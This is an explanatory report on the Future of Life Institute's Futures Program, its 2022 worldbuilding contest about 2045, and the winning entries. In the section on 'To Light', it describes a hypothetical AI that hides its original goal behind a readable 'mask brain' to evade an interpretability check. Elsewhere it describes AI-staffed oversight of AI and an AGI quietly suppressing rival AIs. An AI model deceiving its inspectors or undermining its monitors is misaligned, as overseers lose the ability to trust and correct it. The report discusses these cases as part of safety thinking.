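# The Future of Life Institute's Futures Program: worldbuilding and positive visions of AI

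## What the Futures Program is and why FLI funds hopeful visions

The Futures Program is a team at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from large-scale risk. FLI works on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, with staff in the United States and Europe. Its co-founders include Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who chairs it, and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who is its chief executive. FLI became known for warnings and safeguards, including the Asilomar principles for AI governance and a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Futures is one of its four areas of work, alongside policy and research, communications, and grantmaking.

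FLI launched the program in 2023. According to FLI's *Futures* page, the team first explores possible futures through stories, scenarios, research and forecasting. It then looks for routes to the good ones, and for the policies, decisions and institutions that each route would need. One of its tools is worldbuilding, the construction of a detailed and consistent fictional world. Novelists and film studios use worldbuilding to prepare a setting, and FLI uses it to explore the future of the real world.

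Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist and former entrepreneur, directs the program. The Future of Life Institute's *Emilia Javorsky MD, MPH* biography still listed her as director in July 2026. Anna Yelizarova leads special projects, William Jones is an associate, and Brian Boyd handles relations with faith groups in the United States. Javorsky compares her team to the leafy side of the tree in FLI's original logo, whose other side is dead.

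The program's four lines of work are funding hopeful and plausible stories about technology, supporting religious groups that want a say in AI, addressing how AI may redistribute power, and working on institutions and tools that can withstand rapid change. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*, Javorsky explains why the work on power is more than risk reduction: people cannot choose a future if a few companies choose it for them, so any good outcome must include tools for spreading power. The team is also skeptical of some promises about AI. In 2026 Javorsky published an essay on AI and cancer, and on the institute's podcast she disputed the claim that superintelligence will cure the disease, arguing that poor data, bad incentives and the complexity of biology hold research back more than any shortage of intelligence.

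The religious project exists because religious people's views rarely reach those who decide how AI develops. The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* puts the share of people who hold to a traditional religion at about 84%. Jones, who leads the project, invites essays from religious thinkers and organises meetings with clergy. The Buddhist contribution, *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (Hershock, 2025), tells readers to beware of "utopian futures of nearly effortless satisfaction and frictionless choice", a striking warning for a program devoted to hopeful visions to publish. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a two-day meeting in Washington in June 2026, where the project brought together computer scientists, policy specialists and leaders of several faiths to discuss a papal encyclical on AI.

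### From existential hope to loyal assistants

The ideas behind the program predate it. At the end of 2018, *Planning for Existential Hope* (Conn, 2018) explained that FLI worries about catastrophe because it expects a magnificent future if humanity avoids catastrophe, and that society must first work out what that future should be. In the essay, the researcher Anders Sandberg defined existential risk as a threat to wipe out humanity's future or make it much smaller than it could be, and existential hope as the chance that the future may be far grander than anyone expects. Tegmark also complained that people had put their effort into making technology powerful and neglected "the steering and the destination". The entrepreneur Gaia Dempsey proposed worldbuilding as a way for groups to think about the destination together, partly because it allows several stories at once.

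Dempsey and Aguirre tried this out in March 2019 at the Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, a four-day event near Santa Cruz. The organisers wanted to find out whether a mixed group could develop a shared, concrete and realistic vision of a good future with AI that might inform policy and research. Aguirre recalls that 40 to 50 people came. Small groups each invented a character and described a day in that person's life in 2045. They then designed the systems that life would require, from healthcare to democratic procedure, and merged their results into one timeline. Afterwards, red teams attacked the invented world while blue teams defended it.

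The Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019) gave participants a starting point, a world that has artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers defined AGI as AI able to learn and reason flexibly across many domains, as people do. For its 2022 contest, FLI used a stricter definition, AI at least as good as a human at every task. The 2019 lexicon defines superintelligence as a system dramatically more capable than any person or unaided group at essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI later defined it as AI that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. In Earth 2045, three superintelligent systems, under American, European and Chinese control, keep the peace.

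Ordinary people in this world have fiduciary AI assistants. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another's interest, as a lawyer does for a client, and the assistant would have a similar duty to its owner. Like a lawyer, it would refuse a request to commit an obvious crime and try to dissuade the owner, but it would not inform the police. In the organisers' timeline, a company introduces the idea as a marketing concept in 2029, and the EU and US adopt standards for it in 2032.

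A real research paper, *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020), followed. It calls a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose the remaining ones, and put the user's interests first. The paper argues that disclosure alone will not work, since companies will either bury the notices in terms of use or show so many that people click them away, so the business model has to change too. A provider will always have a reason to bias an assistant's recommendations if it earns money from what the assistant recommends, but not if it earns money only from the assistant's use, through a subscription or the price of a phone. The paper also discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a loyal assistant rescues its user's anniversary dinner by delaying another guest's plane. It answers that a loyal assistant should give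 weight to other people because its user would, but concedes that this does nothing to restrain a user who has no such scruples.

Aguirre doubts that he would have thought along these lines without the worldbuilding. That is probably a fair account of how he came to the subject, but it is weaker evidence for the method. The assistants already appear, with a definition and dates, in the organisers' introduction, so the idea seems to have come from preparing the world rather than from the exercises. The broader proposal, that digital services should owe fiduciary duties to their users, is also older. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) traces it to work by the legal scholar Jack Balkin in 2016. Worldbuilding contributed a concrete product to think about. Lange cites the resulting loyalty work and builds a fuller theory, in which developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith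 and candour and can breach those duties even where nobody comes to harm.

### The case FLI makes

In early 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a worldbuilding contest open to anyone, with more than $100,000 in prizes for plausible and attractive versions of 2045 in which AGI already exists. FLI said it wanted to encourage people to think more positively about the future, gather ideas for its own policy work and projects, find collaborators outside its usual circle, and improve its messages to the public.

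In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre explains why goals matter by comparing a society to a person. Someone who wants a career or a family won't get exactly the life they planned, but they will come closer than someone who drifts. He thinks societies have lately drifted, letting markets and technology carry them along. Avoiding disaster is a goal of sorts, but it gives little guidance on what to build.

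The main weakness of this comparison is that a society, unlike a person, has many wills. Yelizarova acknowledges that even agreeing on a desirable future is a huge challenge. The comparison still supports a more modest claim, that people can only argue about which future to pursue once somebody has described a few.

FLI holds that there are too few hopeful visions of the future because dystopias are so common in the media. It gives no count of films or books, though few readers will dispute the claim. Javorsky says frightening stories attract attention and are also easier to write, because someone writing a dystopia only has to break something that works, while someone writing about a good world must explain how its people solved problems no one has solved yet. Yelizarova concludes that the harder exercise is more valuable.

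Inventing a whole world, with characters and dates, makes writers answer questions that a list of future technologies rarely raises. Aguirre's example is a self-driving car. If a character rides in one after an evening of drinking, the writer has to decide who owns it and whether it records what happens inside. Jumping to 2045 also helps, because people who reason forward from the present tend to adjust it only slightly. The argument for detail is the best-supported part of the case, because the loyalty paper shows what an answer to such a question can lead to, but one example from the organisers' own circle is weak evidence.

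FLI's last argument is about persuasion. It holds that a vivid picture of disaster makes people respond to the mere possibility of it and ignore how likely it is, so they may turn against the technology altogether. Assurances that experts can reduce the danger do not solve this, FLI argues, because they give people no reason to accept any danger in the first place. Only a picture of the benefits does that, and FLI did not think it had a good one. This worry fits poorly with Tegmark's later actions. In September 2025 he took part in a Vatican workshop that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is much closer to the public opposition FLI had feared in 2022.

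### Objections and evidence

One objection is that hopeful stories make people complacent, because those who expect things to turn out well may see no need to act. Yelizarova replies that FLI wants conditional hope, the belief that a good future is achievable if people work for it. Whether audiences take in that condition is an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments come from climate research.

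The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended either in catastrophe or in possible solutions. The catastrophic ending made students with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical that warming was real, which supports FLI's doubts about warnings alone. The result also suggests that solutions may do more good than FLI allows. But in *A Cautionary Note about Messages of Hope*, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) found that good news about progress on emissions left people less motivated to help cut them than bad news did. The good news had lowered their sense of risk, which supports the objection that hopeful messages breed complacency.

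The largest test is by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*. They tried eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured belief in climate change, support for policy, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees. A doom-and-gloom message raised sharing by 12.1%. Belief rose most, by 2.3%, when the researchers made climate change feel close to participants' own lives. Support for policy rose most, by 2.6%, when participants wrote a letter for a child they knew to read as an adult. No intervention increased effort on the tree-planting task, and several reduced it.

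This result is mixed for FLI. People share gloomy messages, which may be why there are so many of them, but sharing a message doesn't mean acting on it. No group in the study read about an attractive future; the closest material was an account of past successes such as the recovery of the ozone layer. The letter is perhaps more like worldbuilding, because participants did the imagining themselves. A contest entrant who must explain how the world avoided war has less room for complacency than a reader who is simply told that it did. But this is an inference from research on another subject. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing how FLI's own worlds or stories affect an audience.

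Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about the long-term future, raised a different difficulty in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021). He thinks a wonderful future is possible, but that descriptions of one tend to put readers off because they sound dull without conflict, make everyone seem to live in the same way, and lack familiar things that readers value. Earth 2045 illustrates the problem. Although it was described as aspirational, its three top-tier AI systems and the people who control them hold a monopoly on nuclear weapons and large-scale force, which many people would consider dystopian.

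Javorsky accepts much of this. One person's utopia is another's dystopia, she says, and no single future could represent everyone. She also sees uniformity itself as a danger. Monocultures are fragile in biology, and she fears that AI systems from one region, trained mainly in English and tuned to one set of values, are already producing a cultural monoculture. For her, a good future keeps many ways of life open. In one of the program's religious essays, written from an Islamic perspective, this includes preserving the option for individuals and communities to refuse AI. This is a real answer to the charge of imposing one taste, although FLI still writes the contest rules and appoints the judges, which must involve some taste. Javorsky also concedes that people are terrible at saying what they want. She would start from the problems they want to solve, such as disease or dirty energy, which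 is a sensible retreat but reduces the role of grand visions.

A remaining objection is that money and attention spent on pleasant futures might do more good preventing an AI catastrophe. FLI's formal answer is that reducing risk has always been only half of its mission. Aguirre adds that a parent who thinks only about accidents is not a good parent, and Javorsky says that dark times are exactly when people need to imagine something radically different. The contest's design is a more persuasive reply, because entrants had to address risk by explaining how their world kept AGI under control and avoided an arms race. These replies don't settle whether a worldbuilding prize does more good than a safety research grant of the same size, and neither Aguirre nor Javorsky offers an estimate.

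## How the 2022 Worldbuilding Contest worked

The organisers set out the contest's terms in January 2022 in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worried about AI. Every entry had to accept seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing the world one sector after another.
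- The US, the EU and China keep a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- Problems remain, but there has been no major war or other global catastrophe.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

FLI soon added a note explaining that it set these assumptions so that entrants would work out how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and sudden shifts of power as AGI arrives. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the contest, Aguirre says the organisers wanted AI to be the one great change and kept the rest of the world close to its present state. He admits there is some tension between a technology that can replace both physical and intellectual labour and a world that still looks familiar, which entrants had to resolve. Yelizarova adds that FLI chose 2045 because most people living in 2022 could expect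 to see it.

### The four parts of an entry

Each entry began with a 23-year timeline, from 2022 to 2045. For every year, entrants had to supply at least two events, such as an invention or a treaty, and one figure, such as a rise in GDP. FLI accepted shorter timelines, though they were at a disadvantage, and disqualified any that covered fewer than ten years.

Entrants also wrote two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045. They then answered fourteen questions in fewer than 250 words apiece, with 500 allowed for a question about who holds power in the US, the EU and China. They had to say how people had kept AGI safe and under control, how the world had avoided arms races, and whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest or many were about equal. They also had to say how much wealth inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient,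 had risen or fallen since 2022, and why. FLI also asked which human rights had become less secure in the US and in a second country, which made it harder to describe a world in which everything had improved.

The last part was a non-text work, such as a picture, video or piece of music, made after the contest opened and no more than five minutes long. Some forum readers said this would put off people who could only write, and one suggested that FLI hire an artist to illustrate the best worlds instead. FLI preferred to encourage teams with mixed skills. All four parts had to fit together. For example, a story might show an institution explained in one of the answers.

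The Future of Life Institute (FLI) required worlds to be plausible and aspirational. Aguirre used "plausible" to mean that a world should be internally consistent, obey the laws of physics and use technology that could exist by 2045. Entrants did not have to choose the most probable future, according to FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* page. An aspirational world was one people would like to live in, though it could still have conflicts and struggles. These loose standards left a good deal to the judges, whom FLI does not name on the contest page.

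### Selection and prizes

The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. It drew 144 teams with 352 members from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists in May. FLI put the finalists' worlds online for public comments and votes, which the judges were to consider in the final ranking. FLI had planned to name the winners on 15 June, but Jones (2022) announced them on 1 July in the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*.

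Entrants could ask their own followers for public feedback, which made it less reliable. The Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, invited its readers to comment on its entry. Jackson Wagner, another finalist, posted a guide to several of his rivals' worlds and recommended his own as the best. The published rules did not specify how much the public's views would count.

The winner was to receive $20,000, the two runners-up $10,000 each, five third-place entries $2,000 each, and ten fourth-place entries $1,000 each, for a total of $60,000. The judges could also give up to five prizes of up to $2,000 each for anything they particularly liked, such as a good film in an entry that had not otherwise won, which could bring the total to $70,000.

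The advertised purse was larger because FLI paid bigger prizes to bigger teams. Aguirre explains that splitting a fixed sum would have discouraged people from working together. A team of five received double, so its first prize would have been $40,000, or $8,000 each, compared with $20,000 for a person working alone. The IEEE Spectrum article *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) put the maximum at $140,000. That is twice $70,000, so it is probably the total if every prize, including the discretionary ones, went to a team large enough to double it.

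### The dispute over plausibility

Many readers of the launch post liked the idea but thought the ground rules contradicted one another. The argument was mostly about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. One reader expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a singularity, technological change so fast that the world becomes unrecognisable. If that is right, the US, the EU and China will not be in their familiar balance five years after AGI. Another reader feared that stories set in a world where that balance survived would teach people false assumptions.

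An organiser replied that FLI had been deliberately conservative. It wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting", and it had changed one thing at a time without claiming that the result was the most likely future. The organiser also cited Metaculus, a forecasting site that Aguirre co-founded, where forecasters gave about a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than 60 months. They therefore considered a faster takeoff about four times as likely, so the forecast showed only that the contest's world was not absurd. The forecast dates from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and is a poor guide to what forecasters expect now.

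A commenter gave a more detailed defence, using a common definition of slow takeoff in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years takes average growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, four years of the first doubling remain and the next doubling takes two more. The economy then doubles in six months, and the singularity comes after that. This leaves at least six years between AGI and the singularity, and the contest needed only five.

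The arithmetic works, but only under a looser definition of AGI than the contest's. A system that met the contest's definition might well push growth far above 9%.

The fiercest critic, a user called Czynski, answered that even this slow takeoff would upset geopolitics, and that the economy would double in less than eight years if an AI could improve itself. The first point has some merit, because China's economy grew at roughly 9% a year for three decades after 1978, and the balance of power shifted a great deal as a result. But this happened without a major war between the great powers. FLI's rules required only an uneasy balance, with other regions on the rise, so growth at that rate would be hard to fit within the rules but wouldn't clearly break them.

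Some readers found ways to fit a fast takeoff within the rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested a world in which AGI holds the real power but releases new technology slowly and leaves many decisions to governments because people want it to. In such a world, the balance between the US, the EU and China would be largely nominal. Czynski, a commenter, thought an AGI this restrained could not stop somebody else from building a less restrained one. Another commenter replied that it could quietly suppress its rivals. A reader who planned to enter and expected AGI to appear abruptly said the five-year requirement was easy to meet.

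Kokotajlo's other criticism was more damaging, because it would apply under almost any ground rules. He worried that writers would reach a good ending by changing things nobody can control, such as the speed of takeoff or the difficulty of making AI safe. He did not object to the good ending itself. He wrote that people asked in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID would make the virus milder, the vaccines better and the public more obedient. A government that based its plans on those stories might impose a lockdown harsh enough to do serious damage but too weak to stop the disease.

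He proposed telling entrants to start from a realistic world and let people's actions improve it, however difficult those actions were, and marking down anyone who played "on easy mode". An organiser agreed that good outcomes are more interesting when people bring them about than when they get lucky, and said FLI would consider adjusting the rules. FLI's contest page lists the same ground rules and does not include his proposal.

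Wagner later returned to the discussion as a finalist and admitted that his world had adopted new ways of governing too easily. He had expected the other entries to be too rosy, but found many surprisingly gloomy about large companies and the climate. They were optimistic instead about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, which many entrants did not seem to consider difficult. This is only one contestant's impression, but it is close to what Kokotajlo had feared.

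Czynski also objected to the contest's whole aim. Drawing on an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that a really good future would frighten people today, so a comforting and familiar one is a lie. Wagner replied that the contest was about 2045, not the final state of civilisation, and that an honest description of a good future should convey that it is good, even when the details are strange. Wagner's argument is more convincing about the stories. Czynski's warning matters more for FLI's plan to draw policy ideas from the entries, because a policy can fail if it was designed for a world that was never possible.

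### Later contests and the Foresight Institute

One of the organisers called the contest the first step in a larger program that would try other assumptions. Later in 2022, FLI partnered with Hollywood, Health & Society and the Writers Guild of America East on a screenwriting contest. Writers submitted television pilots set in a future that most people would like to live in and could reach from the present. Much of the later worldbuilding took place at the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that has promoted ambitious technologies since the 1980s. Its Existential Hope program ran its own challenge about the year 2045. According to Existential Hope, the winning world was "Cities of Orare", where AI-powered prediction markets, which turn people's bets into forecasts, help governments in Africa and elsewhere choose policies.

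In 2025 Foresight launched a free online course that takes about an hour and a half and requires no technical knowledge. elte, who announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, said it was meant to bring in newcomers and would probably contain few new ideas for people already concerned about AI risk. Students imagine a nearer year, 2035, and Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet* starts from a less comfortable scenario than FLI's. AI is still a tool that humans direct, and it speeds up research in fields such as healthcare and energy, but it has disrupted office work, regulation has fallen behind, and many people are missing out on the benefits.

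Students choose a technology, list the values they want to protect and design a way of governing that upholds at least two of them. They then work backwards from their imagined 2035 to events in 2033 and 2030, and name something a person could do today. They must also say which part of their plan is too idealistic, and Kokotajlo had asked FLI for something similar. The course avoids the dispute over takeoff by assuming that none will happen before 2035, which is also a large assumption.

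The course became compulsory for anyone entering Foresight's 2026 challenge. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page listed prizes of $5,000 for the best world and $1,000 each for the best visuals, technology, institution and transformed sector, and for the most inspiring vision. The $10,000 total was far less than FLI's prize money, but the criteria were clearer: imagination, coherence, hopefulness, and ambition that a reader could trace back to the present. Entrants could use AI tools, and Foresight staff reviewed the entries. Foresight also promised to publish every submission.

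Two projects from August 2025 used commissioned scenarios instead of a contest. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* page describes FLI's Tomorrow's AI, an interactive website with 13 scenarios, including bad ones. Foresight's AI Pathways has two scenarios, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviewing experts. In one, powerful but controllable tools give people many of the benefits they expect from AGI. The other follows "d/acc", an approach that favours decentralised, democratic and defensive technologies. Aguirre contributed to the first and Javorsky to the second.

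For an outside test of AI Pathways' plausibility, Foresight and Metaculus also turned milestones from both of its scenarios into forecasting questions and offered $5,000 for the best comments. The prize ended in November 2025, but the questions remain open until 2030 on Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* site, so readers can see which milestones arrive on time. FLI's contest had no such test, although its entrants wrote thousands of dated events that could have been used for one.

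FLI has funded a good part of Foresight's work. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) grant page lists $1,000,000 from the 2022 round for Foresight, which was already running Existential Hope. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended another $290,000 for Existential Hope and a second program, Tech Tree. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* profile lists $247,000 for the worldbuilding course and its toolbox, apparently from 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) record lists $485,000 from the 2025 round to expand Existential Hope. The four grants total just over $2 million, but only the $247,000 was specifically for worldbuilding. None of the grant descriptions mentions AI Pathways or the prizes for the two challenges, though the broader grants may have helped pay for them.

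## The winning worlds and the podcast about them

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine A World* (2023), Guillaume Riesen interviewed members of each team behind the eight top-placed worlds from the 2022 contest. The first two episodes came out on 5 September, and the rest followed weekly until 17 October. FLI stated in a notice on every episode that it did not endorse the ideas discussed, and invited listeners to ask whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer.

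No reliable audience figure seems to be public. Zencastr, one of several platforms that carried *Imagine A World*, shows 78 plays for the episode on the winning world, 33 for the one on "Core Central" and 188 for the one on "AI for the People", which went out on the Future of Life Institute's main podcast feed. These counts leave out Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube, where most people probably listened.

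The podcast ranks seven of the eight winning worlds. "To Light" came first. The podcast puts "Peace Through Prophecy", "Core Central" and "Crossing Points" second, although FLI had planned only two second prizes. It puts "AI for the People", "Hall of Mirrors" and "Computing Counsel" third, and gives no place for "Digital Nations". FLI's planned first, second and third prizes also total eight, so the judges probably moved one entry up from third to second. If so, "Digital Nations" came third. The podcast's notes may instead contain a mistake, though probably not about "Core Central", because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose team created it, announced the second prize in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022).

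### To Light

Mako Yass, a programmer from Auckland who describes himself as a "stray philosopher-designer", wrote the winning world alone. He says in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview about it that he entered because people were calling the contest's ground rules impossible to meet, and he saw flaws in their argument. He chose a hard version of the problem. He expects that as developers train more powerful systems, one will quite suddenly start to make its own plans and seek power, and that nobody will get a second attempt if its goals are wrong.

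His answer is a procedure called Demonstration of Cataclysmic Trajectory, or "demoncatting", which he sets out in an appendix to the entry. Researchers first learn to read the format in which an AI stores its knowledge. They look for symbols whose relations match facts that any well-informed system must hold. For example, if two unknown symbols share a property and one is always above the other, they might stand for the sky and the ocean, which are both blue. Many other pairs would fit, but each further relation rules some out, until only one reading of the whole network is left.

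The researchers then find the process by which the system answers its own internal questions, and insert their own. They do this to bypass the part that has learned to talk to people and may therefore have learned to lie. They ask what the system expects to happen after its release. Yass asks, for example, whether anything like a human would still be walking around in the solar system in 100 years if the system had unmonitored internet access.

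If the answer is no, the researchers take it to world leaders. Yass thinks an AI's own forecast of human extinction would persuade governments that have ignored abstract arguments to act. In his story, it leads to the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, an alliance that every advanced AI laboratory must join and that builds a safe AGI. Virtual reality helps keep the alliance together. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours wearing a headset the size of ordinary glasses, so people can work with outsiders as easily as with colleagues. Yass hopes this makes an arms race between separate organisations hard to sustain.

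Yass claims less for demoncatting than FLI's summary of the episode, which describes tests that could reveal an AI's true intentions. He admits in his appendix that it is not a reliable test of alignment, because a capable system might foresee the inspection. The system could build what he calls a mask brain, a large and readable set of harmless beliefs, while a small hidden part kept the original goal and waited. He writes that he does not know how to prevent this. The test can also raise a false alarm, since a future without recognisable humans might be one in which people had chosen to change their form.

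Yass replies that the method only has to produce a convincing alarm some of the time. That is a fair defence of the method as a way to start an alliance, but the alliance would still need another way to tell when its AGI was safe. The questions are also easy to get wrong. One of his examples identifies humans by their calcium carbonate skeletons, but human bone is mostly calcium phosphate. He includes a check that would expose the mistake, which is to ask the system how many such humans exist today. Riesen asked why a laboratory would look for bad news about its own product. Yass answered that its staff would die too, then conceded that organisations do not always act on such incentives and that he was not sure.

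The finished AGI takes in each person's wishes so closely that it stops being a separate agent and becomes a force called Peace, which mediates between people without ruling them. Drones shaped like doves deliver free Brightmoss, a living drug that prevents disease and slows ageing. People can also undergo "tempering", which moves a mind into a tougher medium. Everyone receives an equal share of humanity's future resources. A few people refuse Brightmoss and live in low-technology communities, where a rumour links the drug to a flesh-eating fungus. Yass regards their deaths as the main tragedy left in his world.

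Some of this is asserted without argument. In the entry, a convention agrees within a week on how to combine everybody's preferences, a line Yass lists among the entry's jokes. He says he would rather publish a prophecy of quick compromise than one of endless conflict. He told Riesen that nobody yet knows how the resource shares would work.

### Core Central

Seven researchers from two neighbouring Cambridge centres wrote "Core Central". Lara Mani assembled the team, which also included Henry Shevlin, John Burden, Beba Cibralic, Catherine Richards, Jessica Bland and Clarissa Rios Rojas. They call the same world "Meraki" in their announcement. In 2045 a supercomputer beneath Antarctica directs a network of continental, regional and specialised systems called Cores, which help run public administration, health and education. Signals take time to cross the planet, so each Core acts largely on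 its own. Burden took the idea from the octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms. The Cores are too alien for people to talk to, so people deal with Avatars, friendly and often embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors and therapists.

The path to safety starts with a series of scares about runaway AI and a large increase in alignment funding from the late 2020s. Developers then base AGI on the general wiring of the human brain. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview, Burden explains that this design permits "intent analysis", which means reading the steps a system plans to take to reach its goal. His example is a copyright filter that is meant to remove unlicensed music but ends up deleting songs from people's memories. The goal sounds harmless, but anyone who could read the plan would stop it. Burden admits that the technical details do not exist yet and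 that a system might deceive itself about its intentions.

After AGI arrives, a UN agency called the Preservation and Alignment Organisation monitors it. About 10,000 people work there alongside parts of the AI system. They check that Core Central takes account of the values of many cultures, and a Core that goes wrong is likely to be removed. The agency's independence is doubtful. According to CSER, an AI system created it, and its inspectors include Avatars, which receive instructions from the Cores. Burden also says that the agency can only preserve alignment that already exists, so the outcome depends on getting the first AGI right.

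Governments adopt the system because it raises living standards and those that refuse fall behind. By 2043 all of them have adopted it, and in 2045 they are about to vote on forming a single world state. The team preferred one AGI because two with slightly different values might fight over how best to help humanity. Burden was still unsure how he felt about the pressure on countries that stay out, and Mani called unity a nice goal but did not know how realistic it was.

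The authors assume that people can choose whether to share their data, but they also suggest that those who share may receive more benefits, which would put those who refuse at a disadvantage. A system that governs by measurement may also end up improving the measurements instead of people's lives. Burden hopes that tracking a very large number of measurements will avoid this, but he doesn't explain why it would.

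### Peace Through Prophecy

Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley begin with the competence of governments. Wagner thinks the response to COVID-19 showed that existing institutions could not cope with AGI, because most countries handled the pandemic badly even though it was a more familiar danger. In the team's world, institutions improve before the real crisis comes.

The story starts in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Most provinces make modest changes, but some let economic models adjust certain tax rates, or combine AI research assistants with prediction markets to judge policies. The experiments go better than expected, and the provinces gain more freedom to try others. As Wagner explains in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, reforms then spread because countries compete for growth and each reform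 makes the next one easier to pass.

The United States ends up with a form of futarchy, a system in which betting markets choose policies. Congress stops passing laws directly and instead debates which measures, such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, to include in an index of national success. Traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index. A law with a good forecast passes automatically if it is easy to understand and respects people's rights.

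Better government does not stop the military race. Armies adopt AI quickly in the 2030s, and governments rush to nationalise laboratories while paying little attention to alignment. In 2038, Chinese and American systems in the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by advising commanders to take a more aggressive posture. Each deployment triggers warnings from the other side's systems. For about a day both countries believe they are being invaded, until high-level talks end the crisis. Wagner calls it the Flash Crash War, after the 2010 stock-market crash in which automated trading programs set one another off.

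This crisis frightens leaders and the public into taking the dangers of AI seriously, even though no misaligned AI causes it. Through the reformed institutions, prediction-market traders and AI-assisted analysts quickly conclude that alignment is the problem to solve. This leads to the Delhi Accords of 2040, which merge the leading AI projects into one international program modelled on Apollo, suppress advanced research outside it and control the supply of chips. The team thinks rivals would sign because all of them fear extinction and none can tell who would win in so strange a future. Wagner compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people would choose fair rules if they did not know their own place in society.

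By 2045 anyone can use near-human AI over the internet, while the hardware and code stay in secure facilities. A few slightly superhuman systems work on medicine and safety under strict limits. Energy is cheap, nobody has to work, and many people earn money from what used to be hobbies. People who share a religion or enthusiasm settle together in small towns.

The early steps are easier to believe than the later ones. Provinces and countries do copy successful policies. But a state that thinks it is ahead in AI has less reason to sign, because it is not behind a veil of ignorance. Prediction markets are a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that it will happen. They can also mislead about ordinary laws, since good results may follow a law that did not cause them. The crisis of 2038 is also conveniently mild, since it frightens everyone but ends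 within a day or so.

Wagner concedes much of this. He describes the contest as a search for the most realistic story under unrealistic constraints, and says humanity gets lucky in his story. Even the cooperative governments he invented might fail to align a superintelligence on a short schedule. He warns against citing his world, or any other entry, as a sign that alignment will work itself out. He also thinks better governance might help a great deal by 2070 but not by 2030, because improving it takes so long.

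### The other five worlds

"Crossing Points" is the work of Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke, Tashi Namgyal, Susan Lechelt and Nicol Ogston, four academics and a British civil servant. In its world, AGIs are expensive, tightly regulated machines that people consult in set places, like oracles, or watch debating philosophy on television. It focuses mainly on people whom designers overlook, including families in Indonesian cities and American extremists who oppose technology.

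Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley wrote "Digital Nations" in Kenya. In their world, countries without territory give people a home and a voice after climate change, and humans raise AGIs, called "digital persons", in nurseries. A built-in aversion to self-improvement and a cap on thinking speed keep the AGIs safe.

"AI for the People" is by Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White (who helped start Occupy Wall Street) and J.R. Harris. In its world, citizens chosen by lot make laws, and people can earn an income by selling their data. AI then lets humans talk with other animals, and humans have to reconsider their place in nature. The entry includes a four-page comic.

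Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith created "Hall of Mirrors", the gloomiest of the eight. Developers keep AGI away from the public while they test it, but narrower AI splits people into media bubbles, and they cannot agree on what is real. Medicine and therapy still improve, and daily life stays fairly calm.

"Computing Counsel", by Mark L, Patrick B and Natalia C, describes a fight between advertisers and ad filters that finally destroys the internet as people know it. Companies expose one another to move their rivals' wealth to their own customers. AI advisers help people make better decisions, and some eventually become their friends.

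There is less information about the other finalists, which included the Millennium Project's entry. Another entrant, apparently also a finalist, commented on Wagner's guide as "the symbiotic sentient lichen" behind World 335.

### How well they work as roadmaps

All three worlds described at length become safe only after a scare leads governments to cooperate. In one, a machine predicts extinction; in another, AI systems run out of control; in the third, two armies nearly go to war. This is awkward for a contest that FLI founded partly because of doubts about frightening messages. All three also put the most powerful AI under a single alliance, network or program. This avoids an arms race but concentrates power, which the Futures Program now works against, and the safeguards on that power are among the least developed parts of these worlds.

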